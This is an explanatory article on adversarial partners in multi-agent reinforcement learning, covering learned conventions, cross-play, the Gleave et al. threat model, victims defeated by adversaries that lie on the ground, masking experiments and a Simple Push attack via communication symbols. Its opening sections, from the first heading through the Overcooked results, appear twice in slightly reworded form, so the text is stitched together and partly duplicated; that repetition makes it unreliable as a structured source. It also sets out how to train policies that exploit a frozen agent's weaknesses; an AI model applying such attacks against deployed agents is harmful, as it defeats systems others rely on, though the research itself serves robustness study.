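# Adversarial partners that exploit learned coordination conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning

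## What is a learned convention, and what does it mean to exploit one?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several software agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Agents that learn together tend to develop conventions, which are habits that work only because the other agents share them, such as keeping to one side of a passage or using a particular signal for an object. A convention can work perfectly within a team and still fail as soon as an agent that did not train with the team replaces one of its members. An adversarial partner is a policy trained to find and exploit this weakness, so that a capable agent fails at a task it has mastered.

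At each step an agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and pays each agent a reward. The rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities of actions, is the agent's policy, written $\pi$. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. With two agents, each one's expected return depends on both policies:

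$$U_i(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the pair of actions, and $R_i$ is the reward function of agent $i$. A best response to a policy is a policy that earns the highest possible return against it.

In a common-payoff game, all agents receive the same reward, so a single function $J$ gives the team's return, and the other agent is a partner. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, and the other agent is an opponent. Most situations outside the laboratory are mixed-motive, meaning that the agents' interests partly align and partly conflict. For example, two drivers at a merge each want to go first, but neither wants a crash.

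"Convention" has a fairly settled meaning in this literature. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining it as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. In the paper's running example, two players each pull one of four levers and score only if they pull the same one. If only one lever scores, any sensible partner will choose it because of the rules. If two levers score, a pair must settle on one of them, and a different pair may settle on the other. Real games require knowledge of both the rules and the partner's conventions. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) cites agents for the cooperative card game Hanabi that came to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card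 was playable, which no human player would guess.

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no single agent gains by deviating. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) treats a convention as one of several equilibria of a coordination game. Two conventions are incompatible if an agent following one and partners following the other are no longer in equilibrium. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) defines a convention as a set of policies that coordinate with one another, such as all the policies that drive on the right. On that definition, an adaptive agent can belong to several conventions, while an agent with one fixed convention is brittle.

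### The corridor game

Two agents meet in a narrow corridor. Each chooses once whether to keep to its own left or its own right, without seeing the other's choice. If both choose left or both choose right, they pass and the team scores 1. Otherwise they collide and the team scores 0.

The usual way to train agents for such a game is self-play, in which an agent learns with copies of itself or with one partner that learns alongside it. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the two agents keep left. Then

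$$J(p,q)=pq+(1-p)(1-q),\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p}=2q-1,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q}=2p-1 .$$

If the second agent keeps left more than half the time ($q>\tfrac12$), the first earns more reward by keeping left more often, which in turn increases the second's reward for keeping left. Random starting weights and chance results in a few early trials determine which side the pair begins to favor. Learning then strengthens that preference until both agents always keep left or both always keep right. They score 1 either way, so the reward doesn't distinguish between the two outcomes.

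Now take one agent from each of two separate training runs and put them in the corridor together. This is cross-play. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the standard measure. If each run produces a joint policy $\pi=(\pi^1,\pi^2)$, with one member for each role, the cross-play score of runs $A$ and $B$ is

$$XP(\pi_A,\pi_B)=\tfrac12\big(J(\pi_A^1,\pi_B^2)+J(\pi_B^1,\pi_A^2)\big).$$

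The average self-play score minus the average cross-play score measures how much the agents depend on arbitrary choices made in training. In the corridor, the self-play score is always 1. Agents from two runs that learned the same convention also score 1 in cross-play, while agents from runs that learned opposite conventions score 0. Over many runs the cross-play score therefore averages one half, which makes the gap one half as well. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the same example with robots that learn to swerve left or right to avoid each other, and crash half the time when they meet robots from another run.

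No pair in the corridor ever scores one half, which is the average of two quite different outcomes. An experimenter who trained only two pairs might see no problem. Wolski and colleagues report that cross-play scores in a much richer game also cluster around several values, so they insist on enough training runs.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a version with ten levers. Two players get a reward of 1 if they both pull the same one of the first nine, and 0.9 if they both pull the tenth. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine because 1 is more than 0.9, so two separately trained agents match only about one time in nine. Both would do far better with the 0.9 lever, the only one they can single out without prior agreement. The paper's training method, other-play, finds this lever by randomly relabelling the interchangeable options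 during training, so that a pair cannot rely on any one of them. Other-play does not help in the one-round corridor, where left and right are exact mirror images and there is no distinct option like the 0.9 lever.

In practice, "separately trained" usually means trained with the same code but a different random seed. To check whether agents from different laboratories would coordinate even worse, Wolski and colleagues varied details of the code for other-play. Pairs from the same implementation averaged 4.89 in their test game, and pairs from different implementations averaged 4.85. Changing only the seed therefore seems to be a fair shortcut, at least for other-play in this game.

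### Why self-play avoids a partner's weaknesses

If the second agent's reward in the corridor game is instead the negative of the first agent's, the game becomes zero-sum. Whenever the first agent chooses left more often than right, the second gains by keeping right, which lowers the first agent's average score. The only equilibrium is for both agents to choose each side with equal probability, and a first agent that does so scores one half on average whatever its opponent does.

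In the common-payoff version, the second agent instead loses reward whenever it exposes a weakness in the first, so it learns to avoid those encounters. Once both agents keep left, neither meets anyone on the right again, and training provides no evidence of what would happen if it did. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that zero-sum self-play repairs weaknesses because it keeps rewarding new attacks, while cooperative self-play avoids those weaknesses and leaves agents brittle.

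Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that in two-player zero-sum games, every equilibrium policy guarantees the best possible worst-case return. No opponent can therefore exploit a policy from fully converged self-play, though training on large games may never converge fully. Common-payoff games with several equilibria lack this guarantee, because an equilibrium policy achieves its equilibrium return only if the partner plays the same equilibrium.

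Carroll and colleagues illustrate the asymmetry between competition and cooperation with two small decision trees. In the competitive tree, an agent that assumes perfect play picks a branch worth 3 and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the common-payoff tree, the agent aims for a joint reward of 8, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst possible outcome. An opponent's mistakes can't leave the agent with less than it planned for, but a partner's mistakes can.

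### Joining a group that already has a convention

Lerer and Peysakhovich provided some of the early experimental evidence, in three environments. In the first, ten agents drive around a grid towards goals, each seeing only its immediate surroundings. An agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, −0.1 for hitting a wall and −5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 training runs of 800,000 episodes, two incompatible conventions appeared, driving on the left and driving on the right. An agent did well among the group it had trained with and worse when placed among nine agents from a run with the other convention.

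In the second environment, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go to that landmark. There are $20\times19\times18=6{,}840$ ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark, and each is a workable convention. A speaker and a listener from separate training runs are very unlikely to share one, and such pairs scored poorly.

The third is a Stag Hunt on an 8 × 8 grid. An agent that steps on a plant earns 1. Two agents that step on the stag at the same moment earn 5 each, and an agent that steps on it alone earns nothing. The conventions here differ in value because hunting together earns more than foraging, but hunting is rewarded only once the partner already hunts competently. Agents trained with ordinary self-play did not learn to hunt together in any run, so the experimenters had to alter the rewards in training to produce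 partners that hunt.

The remedy they tested is to let the newcomer see a little of the group's behaviour during training. Given a set $D$ of observed state–action pairs, each agent maximises its return plus a bonus for agreeing with the data:

$$U_i(\pi)+\lambda\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\log\pi_i(a\mid s)$$

where $D_i$ holds the observations of agent $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the bonus. In traffic, 20 observations, two for each agent, were enough to bring self-play to the right side of the road. Imitation of those 20 observations without self-play produced a poor driver. The data do not have to teach driving. They only have to tip the choice between two ways of driving that self-play can find by itself, just as one glimpse of a passer-by would settle the corridor game. The language task shows the same division of labour. A speaker could learn its part by imitation alone, since it only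 maps three goals to three symbols, but a listener must also learn to navigate, and there imitation failed badly. In the Stag Hunt, moderate amounts of data led agents to the hunting convention, and they then earned more than pairs trained together by self-play.

This assumes that the group has a stable convention and that the newcomer can watch it beforehand. The groups in these experiments also had nothing to gain from the newcomer's failure. None of these conditions holds when the partner is an adversary.

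### The threat model

Most of this research takes its threat model, a statement of what an attacker can do, from *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019). Earlier attacks on reinforcement-learning agents altered the agent's input, for instance by adding faint noise to a camera image. A pedestrian or another driver cannot do this and can influence what the agent sees only by acting in the same world. An adversarial policy is restricted in the same way. It controls one participant and can play against the victim any number of times and observe the victim's actions, but it has no access to the victim's weights or internal activations.

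The victim's policy is frozen while the adversary learns. Gleave and colleagues defend this as realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then fix it before release. It also simplifies the mathematics a great deal. Write $\alpha$ for the adversary and $\nu$ for the victim, and let $T$ be the rule that gives the next state from the current state and both actions. With $\pi_\nu$ fixed, the two-player game collapses into a decision problem for one player, with transition rule and reward

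$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=T(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu),\qquad R'_\alpha(s,a_\alpha,s')=R_\alpha(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu,s'),\qquad a_\nu\sim\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s).$$

Because the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ is fixed, the adversary can treat the victim as part of its environment. That environment doesn't shift during training, as it would if both agents were learning, so any standard single-agent algorithm will work. The adversary still has to learn from experience, since it does not know $\pi_\nu$ and so cannot compute $T_\alpha$ in advance, but it needs relatively few steps. Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries for 20 million steps against victims that had trained for between 680 and 1,360 million.

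In a zero-sum game the adversary simply maximises its own reward. A common-payoff game needs one change, because an agent that maximised the shared reward would be an ideal partner. The attacker therefore swaps the objective and looks for

$$\min_{\pi_\alpha}\,U_\nu(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha),$$

the lowest return to which any partner can hold the victim. Take a corridor victim that keeps left with probability $p$. The shared score is linear in $q$, so the adversary's best choice is always one of the two pure sides, and it holds the victim to $\min(p,1-p)$. A victim that always keeps left drops from 1 to 0. A victim that tosses a coin cannot be pushed below one half, but then it scores only one half with a copy of itself as well.

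### Unfamiliar, uncooperative and adversarial partners

A low score with a new partner does not prove exploitation, because the partner may just be unfamiliar. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) trained teams of four in a game where each agent picks an action and predicts the others' actions, with a shared reward for accuracy. Teams with memory reached 9.97. Teams that received no observations still reached about 9, so the agents had evidently settled on a fixed routine and had little need to watch one another. When two of the four agents were replaced with simple agents that followed fixed rules and were not designed to do harm, the score of the teams with memory fell to 4.80. The network was capable of learning to predict other partners, since agents with memory did so when trained from scratch beside partners whose repeating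 cycles began at a random point.

The drop can be steeper, as in *Overcooked*, a cooking game that Carroll and colleagues adapted for research, in which players share a kitchen, fill pots with onions and serve the soup. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), agents trained together with MAPPO, a standard multi-agent algorithm, scored 18.49 in a cramped kitchen with their own team and 2.99 with ten partners held out of training. The starting policy had scored 9.81 points higher with those same ten partners, so joint training had made the agents worse at working with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained with a machine-discovered learning rule scored 9.96 with those partners, which the paper attributes to greater flexibility. But they scored only 2.81 with their own team, and I would expect agents that have learned less of any convention to lose less when it fails.

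## What is a learned convention, and what does it mean to exploit one?

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several software agents learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Agents that learn together tend to settle on conventions, which are habits that work only because the other agents have them too, such as keeping to one side of a passage or using a particular signal for a particular object. A convention can work perfectly within a team and still fail as soon as an unfamiliar agent replaces a team member. An adversarial partner is a policy trained to find and break such a convention, so that another agent fails at a task it has mastered.

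At each step an agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and pays each agent a reward. The rule that turns observations into actions, or into probabilities of actions, is the agent's policy, written $\pi$. Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the sum of rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ below 1. With two agents, each one's expected return depends on both policies:

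$$U_i(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the pair of actions, and $R_i$ is the reward function of agent $i$. A best response to a policy is a policy that earns the highest possible return against it.

In a common-payoff game, all agents receive the same reward, so a single function $J$ gives the team's return, and the other agent is a partner. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss, and the other agent is an opponent. Many everyday situations are mixed-motive, meaning that the agents' interests only partly overlap. For example, two drivers at a merge each want to go first, but neither wants a crash.

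"Convention" has a fairly settled meaning in this literature. *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney et al., 2021) follows the philosopher David Lewis in defining it as an arbitrary solution to a recurring coordination problem. In the paper's running example, two players each pull one of four levers and score only if they pull the same one. If only one lever scores points, the rules determine the choice, and any sensible partner will make it. If two levers score points, a pair must settle on one, and a different pair may settle on the other. Real games require knowledge of both the rules and the partner's conventions. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) cites agents for the cooperative card game Hanabi that came to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that the newest card was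 playable, which no human player would immediately understand.

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of policies from which no single agent gains by deviating. *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2019) treats a convention as one of several equilibria of a coordination game. Two conventions are incompatible if an agent following one is not in equilibrium with partners following the other. *ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) defines a convention as a set of policies that coordinate with one another, such as all the policies that drive on the right. By this definition, an adaptive agent can belong to several conventions at once, while an agent with one fixed convention is brittle.

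### The corridor game

Two agents meet in a narrow corridor. Each chooses once whether to keep to its own left or right, without seeing the other's choice. If both choose left or both choose right, they pass and the team scores 1. Otherwise, they collide and the team scores 0.

The usual way to train agents for such a game is self-play, in which an agent learns with copies of itself or with one partner that learns alongside it. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which the two agents keep left. Then

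$$J(p,q)=pq+(1-p)(1-q),\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial p}=2q-1,\qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial q}=2p-1 .$$

If the second agent keeps left more than half the time ($q>\tfrac12$), the first scores higher by keeping left more often, which in turn raises the second agent's score for keeping left. Random starting weights and a few lucky early trials determine which side the pair begins to favor. Learning then amplifies that preference until both agents always keep left or both always keep right. They score 1 either way, so the reward doesn't favor one outcome over the other.

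Now take one agent from each of two separate training runs and put them in the corridor together. This is cross-play. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the standard measure. If each run produces a joint policy $\pi=(\pi^1,\pi^2)$, with one member for each role, the cross-play score of runs $A$ and $B$ is

$$XP(\pi_A,\pi_B)=\tfrac12\big(J(\pi_A^1,\pi_B^2)+J(\pi_B^1,\pi_A^2)\big).$$

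The average self-play score minus the average cross-play score shows how much the agents depend on arbitrary choices made in training. In the corridor, the self-play score is always 1. Two runs that settled on the same convention also score 1 in cross-play, and two that settled on opposite conventions score 0, so over many runs the cross-play average is one half and so is the gap. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, describe the same problem in robots that learn to swerve left or right to avoid each other, then crash half the time when they meet robots from another run.

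No pair in the corridor scores one half, though. The average combines two quite different outcomes, and an experimenter who trained only two pairs might see no problem. Wolski and colleagues report that cross-play scores in a much richer game also cluster around several values, so they insist on enough training runs.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes a version with ten levers. Nine give a reward of 1 if both players pull the same one, and the tenth gives 0.9 if both pull it. Self-play settles on one of the nine because their reward is higher, but two separately trained agents then match only about one time in nine. They would do far better with the 0.9 lever, the only one that stands out without prior agreement. The paper's training method, other-play, finds that lever by randomly relabelling the interchangeable options during training,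 so that a pair cannot come to rely on one of them. Other-play does not help in the one-round corridor, because left and right are exact mirror images and there is no distinct third option.

"Separately trained" agents usually come from the same code run with different random seeds. This seems to be a fair substitute for agents from different laboratories, at least for one method in one game. Wolski and colleagues tested whether agents trained with other-play coordinate worse when details of their code differ. Pairs from the same implementation averaged 4.89 in the test game, and pairs from different implementations averaged 4.85.

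### Why self-play avoids a partner's weaknesses

If the second agent's reward is changed to the negative of the first agent's, the corridor game becomes zero-sum. Whenever the first agent chooses left more often than right, the second gains by keeping right, which lowers the first agent's average score. The only equilibrium is for both agents to choose each side with equal probability. A first agent that does so scores one half on average whatever its opponent does.

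In the common-payoff version, by contrast, the second agent loses reward whenever it exposes a weakness in the first, so it learns to avoid those encounters. Once both agents keep left, neither meets anyone on the right again, and training no longer tests what would happen if it did. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) starts from the premise that zero-sum self-play repairs weaknesses because it keeps rewarding new attacks, while cooperative self-play avoids those weaknesses and leaves agents brittle.

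Lerer and Peysakhovich point out that every equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game secures the best possible worst-case return, so no opponent can exploit a policy from fully converged self-play. Training on large games may not converge fully. A common-payoff game with several equilibria lacks this guarantee, because an equilibrium policy's return is guaranteed only if the partner plays the same equilibrium.

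Carroll and colleagues use two small decision trees to show that assuming perfect play is cautious with an opponent but reckless with a partner. In the competitive tree, an agent that assumes perfect play picks a branch worth 3 and gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the common-payoff tree, the agent aims for a joint reward of 8, but the human makes a mistake and both get 1, the worst possible outcome.

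### Joining a group that already has a convention

Lerer and Peysakhovich provided some of the early experimental evidence, using three environments. In one, a traffic game, ten agents drive around a grid towards goals, each seeing only its immediate surroundings. The reward is 1 for reaching a goal, −0.1 for hitting a wall and −5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 training runs of 800,000 episodes, the agents settled on one of two incompatible conventions, driving on the left or driving on the right. An agent did well with its own group and worse with nine agents from a run that had settled on the other convention.

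In the communication task, a speaker knows which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go to that landmark. There are $20\times19\times18=6{,}840$ ways to give each landmark its own symbol, and each is a workable convention. Two agents from separate training runs are very unlikely to share a convention, and such pairs scored poorly.

The team coordination experiment used a Stag Hunt on an 8 × 8 grid. An agent that steps on a plant gets a reward of 1. Two agents that step on the stag at the same moment get 5 each, and an agent that steps on it alone gets nothing. The convention of hunting together is worth more than foraging, but an agent benefits from hunting only if its partner already hunts competently. Agents trained by ordinary self-play did not learn to hunt together in any run, so the experimenters had to alter the rewards to train partners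 that hunt.

The remedy they tested is to let the newcomer see a little of the group's behaviour during training. Given a set $D$ of observed state–action pairs, each agent maximises its return plus a bonus for agreeing with the data:

$$U_i(\pi)+\lambda\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\log\pi_i(a\mid s)$$

where $D_i$ holds the observations of agent $i$ and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the bonus. In traffic, 20 observations, two for each agent, were enough to bring self-play to the right convention. Imitation of those 20 observations without self-play produced a poor driver. The data do not have to teach driving. They only have to tip the choice between two ways of driving that self-play can find by itself, just as one glimpse of a passer-by would settle the corridor game. The language task shows the same division of labour. A speaker could learn its part by imitation alone, since it only maps three goals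 to three symbols, but a listener must also learn to navigate, and there imitation failed badly. In the Stag Hunt, moderate amounts of data often led agents to the hunting convention, and they then earned more than pairs that had learned together by self-play.

All this assumes that the group has a stable convention and that the newcomer can watch it beforehand, and neither holds for an adversary. An adversary also gains from the newcomer's failure, whereas the groups in these experiments gained nothing from it.

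### The threat model

*Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) sets out the threat model, a description of what an attacker can do, that Lauffer and colleagues later built on. Earlier attacks on reinforcement-learning agents altered the agent's input, for instance by adding faint noise to an image. A pedestrian or another driver can influence what a self-driving car sees only by acting in the same world. An adversarial policy is restricted in the same way. It controls one participant and can play against the victim any number of times and observe the victim's actions, but it has no access to the victim's weights or internal activations.

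The attacker faces a frozen victim, one that no longer learns. Gleave and colleagues defend this as realistic, because developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then fix it before release. It also simplifies the mathematics a great deal. Write $\alpha$ for the adversary and $\nu$ for the victim, and let $T$ be the rule that gives the next state from the current state and both actions. With $\pi_\nu$ fixed, the two-player game collapses into a decision problem for one player, with transition rule and reward

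$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=T(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu),\qquad R'_\alpha(s,a_\alpha,s')=R_\alpha(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu,s'),\qquad a_\nu\sim\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s).$$

Because the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ doesn't change, the adversary can treat the victim as part of a fixed environment and train with any standard single-agent algorithm. If both agents were learning, each one's environment would shift as the other improved. The adversary still has to learn from experience, since it does not know $\pi_\nu$ and so cannot compute $T_\alpha$ in advance. Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries for only 20 million steps against victims that had trained for between 680 and 1,360 million.

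In a zero-sum game the adversary simply maximises its own reward. A common-payoff game needs one change, because an agent that maximised the shared reward would be an ideal partner. The attacker therefore swaps the objective and looks for

$$\min_{\pi_\alpha}\,U_\nu(\pi_\nu,\pi_\alpha),$$

the lowest return to which any partner can hold the victim. Take a corridor victim that keeps left with probability $p$. The shared score is linear in $q$, so one of the two pure sides is always an optimal choice for the adversary, and it holds the victim to $\min(p,1-p)$. A victim that always keeps left drops from 1 to 0. No adversary can push a victim that tosses a coin below one half, but such a victim scores only one half with a copy of itself as well.

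### Unfamiliar, uncooperative and adversarial partners

An agent may score poorly with a new partner just because the partner is unfamiliar, so a low score alone does not show exploitation. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) trained teams of four in a game where each agent picks an action and predicts the others' actions, with a shared reward for accuracy. Teams with memory reached 9.97. Teams that received no observations at all still reached about 9, so a fixed routine was evidently enough and the agents had little need to watch one another. The researchers then replaced two of the four with simple agents that followed fixed rules and were not designed to do harm, and the score of the teams with memory fell to 4.80. The network was capable of the task, since agents with memory that trained from scratch beside partners whose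 repeating cycles began at a random point learned to predict them.

The drop can be steeper in Overcooked, a game adapted for research by Carroll and colleagues in which players cook and serve onion soup in a shared kitchen. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), agents trained together with MAPPO, a standard multi-agent algorithm, scored 18.49 in a cramped kitchen with their own team but 2.99 with ten partners held out of training. The starting policy had scored 9.81 points higher with held-out partners, so joint training made the agents worse at working with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained with a machine-discovered learning rule scored 9.96 with the held-out partners, which the paper attributes to greater flexibility. But they scored only 2.81 with their own team, and an agent that has learned less of a convention presumably loses less when its partners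 don't follow it.

As a control for unfamiliarity, Gleave and colleagues ran their victims, which were simulated robots, against an opponent that moved at random and another that did not move. Both were unlike the opponents in training. They won less than 1% of the time in sumo wrestling and in a game where one robot has to run past another, but as much as 30% to 50% of the time in a penalty shoot-out. Few of these victims lost often just because an opponent was unfamiliar, but the shoot-out results show why the control is worth running.

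Refusing to cooperate is different from exploiting a convention. Suppose each agent in the corridor could also stand in the middle, which blocks the way and scores 0 whatever the other agent does. Against a victim that always keeps left, an adversary would do as much damage by blocking as by keeping right. But blocking would reduce any partner's score to 0, so an observer learns nothing about this particular victim from it. Lauffer and colleagues call such behaviour self-sabotage, because the blocker also gives up its own reward in the original game.

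Keeping right is more informative because an agent that also keeps right would score 1 with such a partner. The victim scores 0 only because of its own habit. A partner exploits a convention when it lowers the victim's score through behaviour that some other agent could have coordinated with perfectly. A partner from another training run may do the same damage, but it keeps right by chance and would have done so whatever the victim did. The adversary keeps right because this victim keeps left, and it would have learned to keep left against a victim that keeps right.

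Cross-play estimates an agent's average performance over the available partners, while training an adversary is a search for the agent's minimum performance over all the partners the adversary could become. A successful attack proves that the agent has a weakness, but a failed attack is little evidence of robustness because the search may have missed the true minimum.

An observer could not tell the stranger from the adversary in a single round of the corridor. Gleave and colleagues avoided this problem by attacking their victims in zero-sum games, where an opponent is supposed to hurt the other side. Their reason was that even the optimal policy may be exploitable in collaborative games like driving.

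## Do adversaries win by playing better or by doing the unexpected?

An adversary that beats its victim may simply be the stronger player. To test this, Gleave and colleagues attacked victims in four zero-sum games between robots in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, and then changed what the victims could see. Each robot observes the position, velocity and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints.

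In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line, and a humanoid blocker wins if the runner fails. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out between a kicker and a goalkeeper. In Sumo Humans, two humanoids meet in a round arena, and one wins if it is still standing when the other falls. Sumo Ants has the same rules but uses four-legged robots.

The eleven victims were strong players. Trapit Bansal and colleagues at OpenAI had trained them in pairs, each against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent, and had released the weights. Gleave and colleagues trained their adversaries with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, for less than 3% as many steps as the victims. The only reward came at the end of an episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. Training one adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores. Gleave's team made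 five attempts per victim and kept the best, which is reasonable when the aim is to prove that a weakness exists.

In You Shall Not Pass, the ordinary blocker wins 47% of games against the victim, a runner, while the adversary wins 86% without ever standing up. It drops to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner falls over without any contact. The adversarial goalkeeper in Kick and Defend also stays on the ground.

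In Sumo Humans, a robot that falls over loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in a stable position in the centre. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games. Against the other two victims, the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. A rule change may also have helped it. Bansal and colleagues had scored a game as a tie if a robot fell before its opponent touched it, but Gleave and colleagues dropped that rule so that an adversary could win without contact.

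### Hiding the adversary from its victim

A blocker's unskilled appearance as it lies on the ground is only weak evidence that it lacks skill. Better evidence comes from a test in which Gleave and colleagues replaced the same victim's observation of its opponent's joints with a constant corresponding to a typical starting position. They called this victim "masked" and retrained neither it nor the adversary.

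| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | 1% |

The ordinary blocker does better when the runner is blindfolded, because the runner can't see where to dodge, but the adversary loses nearly every game. The blindfold wouldn't have helped the runner if the adversary had been physically obstructing it, so the adversary wins only because the runner sees it and reacts badly. The other games show the same trend less clearly.

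The adversary wins by taking particular positions to which this runner responds badly, not by playing better. Surprise alone doesn't explain its wins, because the random and motionless opponents in the control experiment were also unexpected and almost never won this game. Many other strange positions do the runner no harm.

Measurements inside the victim's network also suggest that adversaries win by doing the unexpected. Gleave and colleagues recorded the network's activations, the internal values it computes between observation and action, over 20,000 steps of play against each opponent. They fitted a Gaussian mixture model, a statistical description of where data points tend to lie, to the activations from games against one ordinary opponent. Under this model, the activations that the adversary caused were the least likely. In most games, activations from play against other ordinary opponents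 were almost as likely as new activations from play against the original opponent.

Gleave and colleagues present these unusual activations as part of the explanation for the victim's failure. The activations explain little on their own, because the random opponent induced activations only slightly more likely than the adversary's and still hardly ever won outside the shoot-out. In Sumo Humans, even the activations induced by the other ordinary opponents were as unlikely under the model as those induced by the random one. A second analysis, which plots similar activations close together, found that one shoot-out victim's activations were more widely scattered against the adversary than against the random opponent. This is a clue about what goes wrong in the network, but it does not identify which feature of the adversary's posture makes the victim fall.

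### Strength that cannot be ranked

The table also contains a cycle. The normal runner narrowly beats the ordinary blocker, the ordinary blocker beats the masked runner, the masked runner beats the adversary, and the adversary beats the normal runner. The game is therefore not transitive, meaning that no single ranking of the players predicts who beats whom.

A rating system makes the problem precise. Suppose each policy $i$ had one strength score $r_i$, as in the Elo ratings of chess players, and that

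$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}},\qquad\text{so that}\qquad \log\frac{P(i\text{ beats }j)}{1-P(i\text{ beats }j)}=r_i-r_j .$$

The value of sight to the runner would then be $r_{\text{normal}}-r_{\text{masked}}$, whichever blocker it faced. But based on the win rates in the table, that value is about +1.4 against the ordinary blocker and about −6.4 against the adversary, and no single set of scores can give both.

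This was a surprise because the games resemble sports in which professionals reliably beat amateurs. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, suggests that the same expectation may also explain the weakness, since self-play relies on the assumption that a policy that beats its current opponent has become stronger in general. A blocker that lies down presumably loses to most runners early in training, so blockers learn to stand, and runners then get little practice against anything else. The pair can settle into a local equilibrium, where neither gains from a small change in policy but a large one would help. The adversary starts training from random weights, far from the policies the victim has learned to handle. Because it wins more often than the ordinary opponent, the victim and that opponent cannot have reached a true Nash equilibrium.

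The victims' average results don't show how vulnerable they are to adversaries, because they do well against ordinary and random opponents. Gleave points out that a human tester would be unlikely to think of these adversaries, which do not look threatening.

### When more observation makes an agent easier to fool

Extra information never harms an idealised Bayesian reasoner, which can ignore whatever doesn't help, but a trained network may respond to all of it. Seeing the opponent helps the runner in ordinary games but makes it play much worse against the adversary, so Gleave and colleagues suspected that victims become easier to attack as the adversary controls more of what they observe.

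They tested this by comparing the two sumo games. It takes 15 numbers to describe the position of an Ant's joints and 24 for a Humanoid's. The adversary won far less often in Sumo Ants, as they had predicted. But the bodies also differ in ways unrelated to observation. A four-legged robot is harder to topple, and most of these attacks work by making the victim fall over.

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, provide a cleaner comparison. In their version of the game Simple Push, an aggressor and a defender move around two landmarks, and only the defender knows which one is the target. The aggressor earns more reward the closer it is to the target and the farther away the defender is. The attack at first failed. Czempin and Gleave then let each agent send the other a symbol at every step. The symbols affected neither movement nor reward, so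 the best policy was to ignore them. With 50 or 100 possible symbols the attack succeeded, and with 10 it failed. Because the bodies and physics stayed the same, this small test in one game isolates the effect of influencing what the victim observes, which the sumo comparison could not do.

In Simple Push, the aggressor was easier to attack than the defender. After 25 million steps, an adversary playing the defender earned almost twice the return of an ordinary defender, while an adversary playing the aggressor needed around 20 million steps to match an ordinary aggressor. Czempin and Gleave's explanation is that the aggressor has to watch the defender to work out which landmark is the target, so a defender can mislead it with its movements. The defender already knows the target and has less need to watch the aggressor. If they are right, an agent's vulnerability depends less on how much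 it observes than on how much it relies on the other agent's behaviour for information.

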